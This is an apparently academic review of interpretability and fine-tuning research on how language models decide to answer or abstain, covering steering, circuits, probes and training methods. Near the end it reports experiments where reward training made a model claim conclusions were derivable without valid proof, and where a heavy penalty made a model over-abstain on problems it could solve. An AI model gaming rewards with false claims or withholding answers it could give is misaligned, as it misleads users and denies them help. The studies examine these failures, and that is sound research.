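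Next, they used sparse autoencoders to find features active at the last token of a name. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones, or the reverse. To find features that work across subjects, they ranked them by their lowest score across the four kinds of name. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown names was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on the film title "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known names was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

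The researchers used autoencoders trained on the base model to steer the chat model, which Google had fine-tuned partly on examples that encourage it to decline instead of hallucinating. In the 2-billion-parameter version, adding the "unknown" feature raised abstention on questions about unknown names to almost 100%, and adding the "known" feature lowered it slightly. The researchers also removed the "unknown" direction d from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, by replacing each row w with w − (w·d)d, where d has length 1. No part of the model could then write along that direction, and abstention fell sharply.

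Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reused a mechanism the base model already had. If fine-tuning had built a new detector of unfamiliar names along new directions, removing the base model's direction should have had little effect. Reusing the existing mechanism would be a readout change. Fine-tuning might also have sharpened the signal, but they didn't compare its strength before and after.

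The removal experiment is stronger evidence than the steering experiment, because the steering vectors had about twice the norm of the residual stream. Activations that far outside the normal range can have effects that the natural signal never has. The results were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" feature seems to affect recall as well as abstention. Some attention heads in Gemma retrieve facts by attending from the end of the prompt to the name, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. A steered model might abstain because it can no longer retrieve the fact. Forcing the model to answer would test this, since its accuracy should fall if steering disrupted recall.

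Recognising a name also differs from knowing a particular fact about it. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was active on text about undisclosed or undecided matters. Among questions the model answered, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how recognizing a name affects the replies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the neurons in parts of the model with 30 million features, many of them interpretable. They could then trace which features raise or lower the activity of others on a given prompt, and check the result by changing those features in the original model.

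When Haiku merely continued a sentence about Michael Batkin, it made up a sport for him, pickleball. When asked as an assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. The tracing showed that the conversation format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model apparently declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress it, and the model replies "Basketball".

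Boosting the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical".

The same circuit may explain how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Although the model couldn't answer correctly, his name had weakly activated the known-name features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the known-name features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

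Abstention training could change such a circuit in several ways. It could raise the default activity of the "can't answer" features, which would be a threshold change. The model would then avoid the Karpathy error only by also declining more questions it could answer. Training could also make those features depend more on a separate signal of failed recall, which would be a readout change. Or it could make the "known answer" features respond to the requested fact instead of the name, which would be a representation change.

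It is unclear how general this circuit is. Lindsey and colleagues could trace the model's computation satisfactorily for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the features they identified are probably only part of the mechanism.

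### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their measure uses the model's scores for its first output token. They first collected tokens that begin abstentions, such as the opening of "Don't know", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The margin is

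Δ = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token).

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In one of the paper's examples, an unanswerable question gave a margin of 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the best abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

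The unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, came with a passage that lacked the answer, or needed several documents, one of which had been removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones (11% to 41% across models).

To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each attention head and each MLP layer (which processes every token separately) by a gate between 0 and 1. They froze the model's weights and tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Starting from that solution, they tuned the gates twice more, once while also pushing them toward 1 and once while also pushing them toward 0.

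Gates on irrelevant components follow the pressure to open or close. The researchers classify a component as promoting commitment to an answer if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2% of each model's components.

Nguyen and colleagues also tracked the margin across the layers. It rose over the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. It then fell sharply on those questions, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through on unanswerable questions that the model answered. The researchers conclude that models commit early and that later abstention signals often fail to reverse the commitment.

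This analysis may place abstention too late in the model because it counts only what each component adds directly to the final scores. If an early component detects a missing premise and passes this information to later layers, the analysis would attribute little of the abstention to it. The later layers might only be converting that earlier signal into an output.

The names of the two groups can also be misleading. The gates respond to how well a component helps separate the two kinds of question, so a "commitment" component may be selected because it lowers the margin on unanswerable questions. This could explain why, surprisingly, removing the commitment components flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Removing them also lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for an equal number of random components.

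Amplifying the components produced effects closer to what their names suggest. The table's first three rows were calculated from average error rates on held-out questions, without amplification and with up to threefold amplification. The last row describes a small classifier trained on the outputs of the circuit's components. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions was calculated from its overall accuracy of 81.4%, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

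| Decision | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model unchanged | 70% | 32% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Commitment components amplified | 58% | 21% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Abstention components amplified | 80% | 42% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Classifier reading the circuit | 76% | 13% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Amplification moves the criterion but hardly changes d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of question. A threshold change would have the same effect. The unchanged models wrongly abstained about as often as they wrongly answered, so they had no general bias towards answering. Their main problem was that they distinguished the two kinds of question poorly.

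The classifier discriminated much better, mostly by abstaining less on answerable questions. A plain logistic regression on the same component outputs raised accuracy by 10.6 points, compared with 12.2 for the classifier. The models therefore compute useful information that they lose when they sum the components' contributions, and weighting those contributions better could recover some of it. Abstention training could in principle learn such weights, which would be a change to the readout.

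Some of the classifier's advantage may come from the questions' wording. Without retraining, it raised average accuracy on SelfAware from 67% to 76% across 12 models, but word frequencies alone can separate that dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions well. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't cover failed recall, as in the DuBridge example.

### Abstention as a decision based on confidence

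*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o on 1,000 answerable factual questions with four options each. The researchers measured the model's confidence as the calibrated probability of the option it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

The earlier confidence predicted abstention better than did the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant documents could be found, with a standardised effect about ten times that of the strongest alternative. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Training may therefore be able to adjust this threshold without teaching the model a rule about topics or rare names.

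A model can use its confidence even when that confidence poorly predicts whether it is right. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. Its stated confidence, which the researchers collected in a separate prompt, also helped predict abstention, though it tracked correctness less well than the probabilities did.

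Because GPT-4o's activations are not public, the researchers used Google's Gemma 3 27B for steering. They selected questions the model had answered correctly and, for each one, subtracted its probability for abstaining from its probability for the best answer. To get the steering direction, they took the mean activation on 25 questions with a large difference and subtracted the mean on 25 with a small difference.

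When steered along this direction, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence end and 7.0% at the high-confidence end. The added vectors were at most 6% as long as the residual stream, so they didn't overwhelm the model's other activity, as Ferrando and colleagues' much longer vectors might have. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers were therefore right about 51% of the time, so Gemma's abstentions were not very selective.

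The researchers attribute 67% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that maps confidence to abstention. This division is hard to interpret because their measure of confidence includes the probability of choosing to abstain, which is almost the outcome being explained. The steering direction has the same problem, because the questions with a small difference had both a lower probability for the best answer (0.29 compared with 0.64) and a higher probability for abstaining (0.27 compared with 0.12). A vector that only made abstaining, the fifth option, more likely could produce much the same result as one that lowered the model's confidence in its answer.

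### A direction for impossible questions

Du and Hu defined their direction by the type of question rather than by the model's tendency to abstain. They took the difference in mean activations between impossible and valid questions in mathematics and code, after removing the 100 directions along which activations on valid questions vary most.

Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, this direction separated the two kinds of question with a mean AUROC of 0.939. Without the removal step, the plain difference in means still reached 0.907. The models often answered the impossible questions anyway.

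Du and Hu then steered four of the models. Adding the direction to valid questions should make a model treat them as invalid, and subtracting it from impossible questions should make the model stop pointing out the problem. The table shows the largest increase in these changes, in percentage points, over random directions of the same length.

| Model | Code, adding | Code, subtracting | Mathematics, adding | Mathematics, subtracting |
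| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 44 | 33 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 40 | Below 30 | 48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37 | 52 | Below 30 | Below 30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22 | 24 | Below 30 | 42 |

The direction clearly influences the reply, but the size of the effect varies by model and subject. Strong steering can also make a model produce degenerate text. On questions about a supplied passage, the strongest steering seemed to change 34% of Mistral's replies, but this fell to 4% once Du and Hu excluded degenerate text. They relied mainly on language models to label the replies.

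Steering made the models start or stop pointing out that something was wrong with the question. It almost never made them say "I cannot" or "I do not know". This is some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the direction just promotes stock refusal phrases.

Du and Hu compared impossible questions where the model pointed out the problem with those where it answered anyway. The direction separating the two groups had a cosine of about 0.40 with the direction for impossibility and 0.08 with the direction for safety refusal. Recognising a problem and pointing it out therefore overlap, but a model can recognise that a question is impossible without saying so.

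The signal existed before post-training. In six base models, the direction separated valid from impossible mathematics questions with an AUROC of about 0.98. Post-training did little to align this direction with the one for safety refusal. The cosine similarity between the two was on average 0.037 higher in the instruction-tuned versions, and the largest increase was 0.110.

This comparison doesn't show whether post-training linked recognition to abstention. Du and Hu couldn't compute the base models' direction for pointing out a problem, because those models don't follow instructions reliably enough. A base model's "safety-refusal" direction may mostly encode harmful content.

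### One abstention direction or several

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared abstention on ambiguous questions, abstention on questions beyond the model's knowledge, and safety refusal. For each type, they built 64 pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that should make the model decline. One pair is a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the 2006 version specified. Another is a question about who wrote a novel, either *Pride and Prejudice* or an invented title.

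The researchers computed a direction for each kind of prompt and used these directions to steer models, mainly Qwen3 4B. Adding a direction in the middle layers generally made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. The model already refused every harmful request, so adding a direction could not increase refusals there. Directions from matched pairs worked better than directions from separately collected datasets, but the test prompts were constructed in the same way as the matched pairs, which may have favoured those directions.

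Steering along the direction for one kind of declining often affected another kind. For example, the researchers asked the model who plays an invented character called Susie Trenton in a film. Normally the model expressed uncertainty, but after they subtracted the safety-refusal direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Steering along the knowledge or safety direction affected both other kinds of declining, whereas steering along the ambiguity direction affected declining for lack of knowledge but not for safety.

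These cross-effects occurred although the directions had cosines of only 0.09 to 0.19. But at a cosine of 0.19, a push of length 16 along one direction also moves the activations by about 3 along the other, and Itai and colleagues found noticeable effects even from short pushes.

The low cosines appear to conflict with Son and colleagues' finding that the directions for abstention and safety refusal mostly overlap. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

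| Study | Prompts for abstention and safety refusal | Activation space | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Son and colleagues | Same topic and template | Full | 0.70 to 0.79 at the best layer |
| Itai and colleagues, unknown facts | Different templates | Full | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues, ambiguity | Different templates | Full | 0.09 |
| Du and Hu | Different datasets | Full | Mean 0.24, up to 0.78 |
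| Du and Hu | Different datasets | Variation among valid questions removed | Mean 0.10 |

The choice of activation space can greatly change the cosine similarity between two directions. Suppose the abstention direction is s + u and the safety-refusal direction is s + v, where s is a shared part and s, u and v are at right angles to each other. If s is twice as long as each of u and v, the cosine is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Removing s from both directions reduces the cosine to 0, although the model hasn't changed.

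Whether to remove the shared part depends on what it represents. Du and Hu attribute about four fifths of their full-space cosine to variation among valid questions, such as differences in topic and format. Removing those differences seems reasonable, but valid questions also vary in how confident the model is about them, so removing all the variation among them could discard part of a general tendency to hedge or decline.

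Itai and colleagues also used the full activation space, so the choice of space can't explain their low cosines. Their prompts are a more likely reason. They matched the two prompts within each pair, but their knowledge prompts are trivia questions and their safety prompts are instructions. Son and colleagues matched all four prompts in each set, which removes many irrelevant differences between abstention and safety refusal.

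Close matching can also introduce the same irrelevant difference into both directions. In Son and colleagues' prompts about phone numbers, for example, both comparisons replace a person with an institution. If many sets share such a pattern, it would raise the cosine between the two directions. The researchers checked whether shared templates made the declined prompts look alike and found that the answerable prompts were even more alike, but this check doesn't test for a shared difference between declined and answerable prompts.

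Both directions probably also include preparation for declining, since at the last layer the direction they share promotes words like "sorry" and suppresses words like "sure". The studies may therefore all be right about different stages. A model can recognize impossible questions and harmful ones in nearly separate ways, even if both lead to a common process for declining.

### What steering cannot settle

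An added vector can affect the output without passing through the model's normal decision. A vector αd added at one layer stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. Ignoring the final rescaling, it changes the difference in logits between an abstaining and an answering token by

α(u_abstain − u_answer)·d,

where each u is that token's row in the output matrix. If this number is large, steering can make the model abstain even if no later layer uses d as a signal of doubt. Researchers could calculate this direct effect and compare it with the total.

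Even a change in the model's written reasoning doesn't prove that its beliefs changed. When Itai and colleagues added the ambiguity direction to Qwen's activations on a question about an unspecified bill, Qwen wrote in its chain of thought that the question was ambiguous and then asked which bill the user meant. Adding the direction may have strengthened an internal judgement that the question was ambiguous, or it may have made the word "ambiguous" more likely, after which Qwen continued consistently with what it had written.

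A better test replaces an activation with a naturally occurring one, such as the activation from a matched question the model can answer. This avoids extreme values, although the replacement can still carry information about wording and topic along with the knowledge signal. Also forcing the model to answer would help show whether the intervention changed recall or only the decision to abstain.

Testing whether abstention training changed a signal's effect on the reply requires applying the same intervention to the model before and after training. Son and colleagues had suitable pairs of models but describe steering effects only for the tuned copies. Li and Gu compared the two versions of their model using probes, not interventions. The other steering studies here used models that had already been through post-training, so they can't show whether abstention training changed the signal's effect.

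Such a comparison should also account for how often each version abstains without the push. Under a simple threshold change, the same push should move z(abstention rate) by the same amount in both versions, but the change in percentage points could differ greatly. For example, Pramono and colleagues' steering raised abstention from 0% to 1% under one prompt and from 11% to 54% under another. The second increase is a shift of about 1.3 in z, which would also take a rate of 0.01%, which rounds to zero, to 1%. Their result is therefore compatible with a change in threshold alone, even though the raw percentages make the signal look much more influential under the second prompt.

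## How knowledge and abstention shift during fine-tuning

Methods such as R-Tuning label questions as known or unknown once, before training starts. During training, the model can learn some answers, lose others, and become more or less likely to abstain on questions outside the training data. Abstention training can therefore make the model abstain too often, and fine-tuning for another purpose can undo abstention training.

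### Labels that conflict with what the model can recall

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu and colleagues trace over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the training labels. One kind, static conflict, occurs when questions that produce almost the same activations in the model have different labels. Suppose the training data includes ten such questions about the birthplaces of minor composers. The model gets four right and six wrong, so the fine-tuning data keeps the answers to those four and replaces the other six with "I don't know". Because the activations are so similar, the model can't tell the two groups apart. The best it can do is give "I don't know" a probability of 0.6 on every question. If it always gives its most probable response, it will abstain on all ten, including the four it could have answered.

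Suppose training on the rest of the data improves the model's recall enough that it could answer two of the six questions. Their labels are still "I don't know", so further training on them teaches the model to abstain even when recall succeeds. This dynamic conflict weakens the link between the knowledge signal and the reply. Wei and colleagues suspected the same problem when they trained TruthRL with fixed labels.

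Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, reduces static conflicts by keeping the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain, which leaves a gap in certainty between the two groups. This selection also drops the questions that the model confidently gets wrong, so the model gets little training in abstaining on its misconceptions.

CRaFT finds dynamic conflicts with a rehearsal step. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on 1,000 questions that the model already answers correctly and confidently, then remeasures accuracy on all the training questions. Rehearsal teaches no new facts, so it shows how fine-tuning alone affects recall. CRaFT then removes the unknown questions on which accuracy rose.

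On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rehearsal raised the probability that Llama 3 8B Instruct assigned to the right option for 69% of the questions where that probability had started below 0.5. On TriviaQA, where the researchers measured accuracy by counting correct answers among ten samples, accuracy rose on only 12% of the low-scoring questions.

The 69% probably overstates how much the model learned, because any increase counts, however small, and only 13% of the MMLU questions that started at 0.5 or above improved. A model that had only become less confident in its choices would show a similar pattern. The TriviaQA figure comes closer to measuring newly recalled facts, although some of those gains will be due to sampling chance.

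The next table compares versions of the same Llama model on MMLU. The values of d′ and the criterion are based on the assumption that any drop in correct answers from the first row consists of abstentions on known questions, and any drop in wrong answers consists of abstentions on unknown ones.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | – | – |
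| Untrained, prompt permits "I don't know" | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tuned on answers only | 69.5% | 30.5% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Tuned with correctness labels, as in R-Tuning-R | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Tuned with CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Both kinds of abstention training reach roughly twice the d′ of prompting, so they do more than move the threshold for abstaining. The model may have connected its knowledge signal more closely to abstention, or it may have learned which MMLU subjects it tends to fail.

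CRaFT differs from the simpler recipe mainly in its criterion. It makes the model abstain two and a half times as often, and 47% of the additional abstentions replace correct answers. It produced fewer correct answers than the simpler recipe in seven of eight comparisons, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a remedy for over-abstention. It scores better on their combined measure because it also removes many wrong answers.

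### Choosing training data with a probe

GeoDe (geometric denoising), a method from An and colleagues, trains only on the quarter of questions farthest from a probe's boundary. They fit the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and apply it to the remaining training questions. For the tenth of questions closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC is below 0.6, so it barely distinguishes known from unknown questions.

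The researchers also use the probe to set the training targets for the remaining questions. Questions it classifies as "known" keep their reference answers, and those it classifies as "unknown" get "I don't know". The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of search queries not used for training. The score combines how well the model answers questions it originally knew with how well it abstains on the others, and a perfect score is 100.

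| Training questions | Labels from | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | Correctness | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Random selection | Probe | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Ten sampled answers all right or all wrong | Correctness | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Quarter nearest the boundary | Probe | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Middle quarter | Probe | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Quarter farthest from the boundary (GeoDe) | Probe | 77.6 | 61.6 |

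Most of GeoDe's advantage comes from selecting clear-cut questions, since using the probe's labels on a random selection gave mixed results. Keeping only questions the model answers consistently achieves nearly half of GeoDe's gain over correctness labels, without access to activations. Training on even the most ambiguous quarter of questions gives a score within five points of GeoDe's, so much of the training's effect doesn't depend on clean labels.

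An and colleagues describe their method, GeoDe, as training on the model's internal belief. Unlike training on correctness, GeoDe teaches the model to abstain after a lucky guess, when its answer is right but its activations resemble those on questions it usually gets wrong. If the model is wrong but its activations indicate confidence, GeoDe teaches it the reference answer. The model learns a new fact but isn't trained to abstain on confident mistakes.

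"Belief" is a generous term here, because the researchers fitted the probe to predict correctness. Still, the labels depend only on a direction that already exists in the model's last layer, so to learn them the model needs a stronger connection from that direction to "I don't know", but no new signal. GeoDe's results are therefore what we would expect if fine-tuning changed the readout, but An and colleagues did not probe the trained models to check.

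### How learning answers can remove abstention

The MMLU table also shows how easily a model can lose the ability to abstain. When the prompt permitted "I don't know", the untrained model abstained on 33% of the questions. After fine-tuning on correct answers alone, it abstained on none, though it answered slightly more questions correctly than the untrained model did under the ordinary prompt. It kept its knowledge but stopped abstaining, as would be expected if fine-tuning had changed its threshold for answering.

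On TriviaQA, fine-tuning on answers also damaged recall. The share of correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, and the model abstained on 6.9% of questions. Even if it knew the answer every time it abstained, it could have answered only 61.9% correctly. The researchers updated every weight for TriviaQA but used LoRA for MMLU, which may explain why the results differ. Researchers who sorted questions by the original model's answers would count some of these forgotten facts as known and mistake correct abstentions for over-abstention.

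Two papers from 2024 help explain such losses. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about what it had known before. Fine-tuning therefore changed the model's knowledge, or at least what it could reliably recall.

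Kang, Wallace and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model answers unfamiliar questions in much the same way as the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data were answered. It makes a plausible guess if those examples had specific answers and abstains if they had "I don't know". This suggests that the model can already detect unfamiliarity to some degree, and that training determines how it responds when it does.

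*SEAT*, by Shen and colleagues, shows that fine-tuning can severely reduce appropriate abstention. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on invented facts or recent news until the models reproduced them almost perfectly, then asked the models unrelated questions they could not answer. After full fine-tuning, human judges found no appropriate abstentions for either model with any of the three training sets, and LoRA preserved at most 15%.

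For example, the original Llama model answered that it was not aware of any death announced by Kevin Farrell on 21 April 2025. After full fine-tuning on invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." The correct answer was Pope Francis, who died after the model's training data ended.

Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to representational drift, in which fine-tuning moves the activations for unfamiliar questions along with those for the new facts. Their evidence that familiar and unfamiliar questions are no longer separated is a plot of last-layer activations along a few principal components. The plot leaves out directions with less variance, and a probe might still separate the questions along one of those.

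They also derive a mathematical bound showing that abstention can't fall sharply unless the last-layer activations move a long way. But the model computes its reply from those activations, so if its output matrix stays fixed, any large change in its replies requires them to move. The bound therefore applies whether fine-tuning erases the internal signal or only changes the threshold for abstaining. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about what survives fine-tuning. Fitting new probes to the fine-tuned models from *SEAT* would be a good way to test the two accounts.

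To prevent the loss, Shen and colleagues freeze a random 80% of the weights and update the rest. They also make a copy of each training question with an invented subject, and penalise the model for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities on it. The penalty is

KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned),

averaged over these altered examples. The table shows how often the Llama model abstained appropriately after learning one set of invented facts.

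| Fine-tuning method | Appropriate abstentions |
| --- | --- |
| All weights | 0% |
| All weights, with the penalty | 63% |
| Random 20% of weights | 81% |
| Random 20% of weights, with the penalty | 95% |

Sparse updates greatly reduced the drift on unfamiliar questions, while the activations for the new facts still moved. The success of sparse updates supports the drift explanation but doesn't show which part of the drift matters. The penalty affects abstention more directly, because the original model usually abstains on invented names and the penalty trains the fine-tuned model to keep doing so. This is still a form of abstention training, with the original model as the teacher, even though nobody has to write examples of abstention.

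### Abstention through the stages of post-training

Kirichenko and colleagues tracked abstention through the stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training process applied to Llama 3.1. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preferences between responses, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the table, abstention is the model's average abstention rate on questions that call for it, and accuracy is measured on the answerable questions.

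| Stage | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

The averages combine increases and decreases in abstention. In the 8-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning raised abstention on most kinds of question but sharply lowered it when the question lacked necessary context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions. We would also expect this drop from Kang and colleagues' finding, since a model that rarely sees examples of abstaining when context is missing is unlikely to learn to do so.

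Reinforcement learning lowered abstention by one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues treat this as a sign that training on checkable answers harms abstention, but the difference is small given that the study's automated judge matched human labels 88% of the time.

Abstention fell much more in two reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the relevant questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model it was based on. The other, s1.1, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. Their developers trained both models to imitate written reasoning, so these falls can't be attributed directly to reinforcement learning.

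The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought but then gave a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, with no change to its weights, raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or lowered it. At least part of the failure to abstain therefore seems to come from how the model turns its reasoning into a reply.

Later work supports this diagnosis but not the idea that reinforcement learning is harmful in itself. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned models from six families. The reasoning models again did worse at abstaining relative to answering, even though they needed at most about the first quarter of their chain of thought to identify what was missing.

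The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the right outcome and penalize the model for continuing to reason after it had decided whether the question was complete. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and chains of thought became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer. Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the datasets, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks.

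In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also improved abstention in a 3-billion-parameter model while preserving its performance on answerable questions. They rewarded the model for correct answers and, on unanswerable questions, for abstaining and correctly identifying what made the question unanswerable. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise or lower abstention, depending on what it rewards.

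### When the penalty is too large

A stronger incentive to abstain can simply make the model more cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the abstention reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination, as one would expect if the reward shifted the model's threshold for answering.

In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov show that training a model to abstain can go badly wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. Before training, 70% of its answers were right. If the model had a 70% chance of being right on every problem, answering and abstaining would have the same expected reward at c = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

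The model answered at least 60% of the test problems when the penalty c was about 3, but two runs with c at about 9 ended with it answering at most 20%. The larger penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, but a model that gets 70% right overall can probably solve many individual problems more than 90% of the time. The training seems to have taught it to abstain on some of those too.

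One reason may be that each update affects more than the question that prompted it. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this in a separate task, in which a 3-billion-parameter model judged whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one puzzle shifted the model's verdict by about the same amount on derivable and underivable puzzles, as if all the puzzles shared a single bias. Li and Gu found similar gradients across many unanswerable problems, which also suggests that learning from a few examples can spread widely.

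The logic task allows a rare comparison of internal signals before and after a policy failure. Training rewarded the model for saying "derivable" even without a valid proof, and in some runs the model came to say "derivable" on at least 80% of the underivable puzzles. A frozen probe applied to ten such models still separated derivable from underivable puzzles with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

However, the scores for underivable puzzles had shifted so far that the probe's original cut-off classified 55 to 98% of them as derivable. The activations had changed, but they still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle. The probe can't have been detecting only the answer the model was about to give, because the model gave mostly the same answer to both kinds. This task involves false claims rather than abstention, but the result shows that a model's output policy can change drastically without erasing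 a signal that the policy doesn't use.

Training also changed the model's competence. When a program checked the model's justifications for "underivable", the share that were valid rose from 77% to 86–87% in runs near the point where making false claims began to increase reward. When the reward was random but had the same initial average, the share stayed near its starting level. A model that stops attempting answers too early in training also stops getting this practice, so it may never recover from becoming too cautious.

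### Tracing abstention to training examples

If fine-tuning can change abstention so easily, one might hope to find the examples responsible. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried this with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The influence of an example z is

I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

f measures how much probability the model assigns to correct abstentions on 300 test questions, L(z) is the training loss on example z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A positive score predicts that giving z more weight would increase abstention.

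In one high-scoring example, the question is what the social security number of Alice from Wonderland is, and the response explains that she is a fictional character. In another example, with a negative score, the question is whether two musical works are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them at length.

For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted. The scores therefore don't identify a small set of examples that the model's abstention depends on. Many examples may teach the same behaviour, so that removing a few has little effect.

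Rewriting the responses worked much better. Replacing them with "I don't know" and similar phrases raised abstention, and replacing them with direct answers lowered it. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. The effect of rewriting the highest-scoring examples often faded as training continued, while the effect of rewriting the lowest-scoring ones tended to grow.

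Luo and colleagues also measured where the selected examples lay along an internal direction for unanswerability. The selected examples scored above average but were not the highest-scoring. Rewriting the responses in the highest-scoring examples to abstain added little, probably because many of them already abstained.

The increase in abstention was concentrated on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds mainly used to compute the scores. A uniform threshold change would have affected every kind of question. Training may have strengthened the readout for those two kinds or lowered separate thresholds for them. The researchers did not compare the models' internal signals before and after rewriting, so the results don't show which change occurred.

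### What fine-tuning adds to existing signals

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues compared existing and trained signals more directly. They trained models to predict whether their own answers were correct, using about a thousand graded examples. Fine-tuning with LoRA worked better than fitting a probe to frozen activations. Terven and colleagues' later result with a model fine-tuned to judge answers is consistent with this.

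Fine-tuning can therefore produce a clearer signal than the one a simple probe finds in the original model. This changes the model's representations but doesn't require new facts about the world. The original model may hold the relevant information across several layers and tokens, and fine-tuning can bring it together in one place. However, both studies trained models specifically to assess answers. Ordinary abstention training is less likely to produce such a signal if a cruder one already earns most of the reward.

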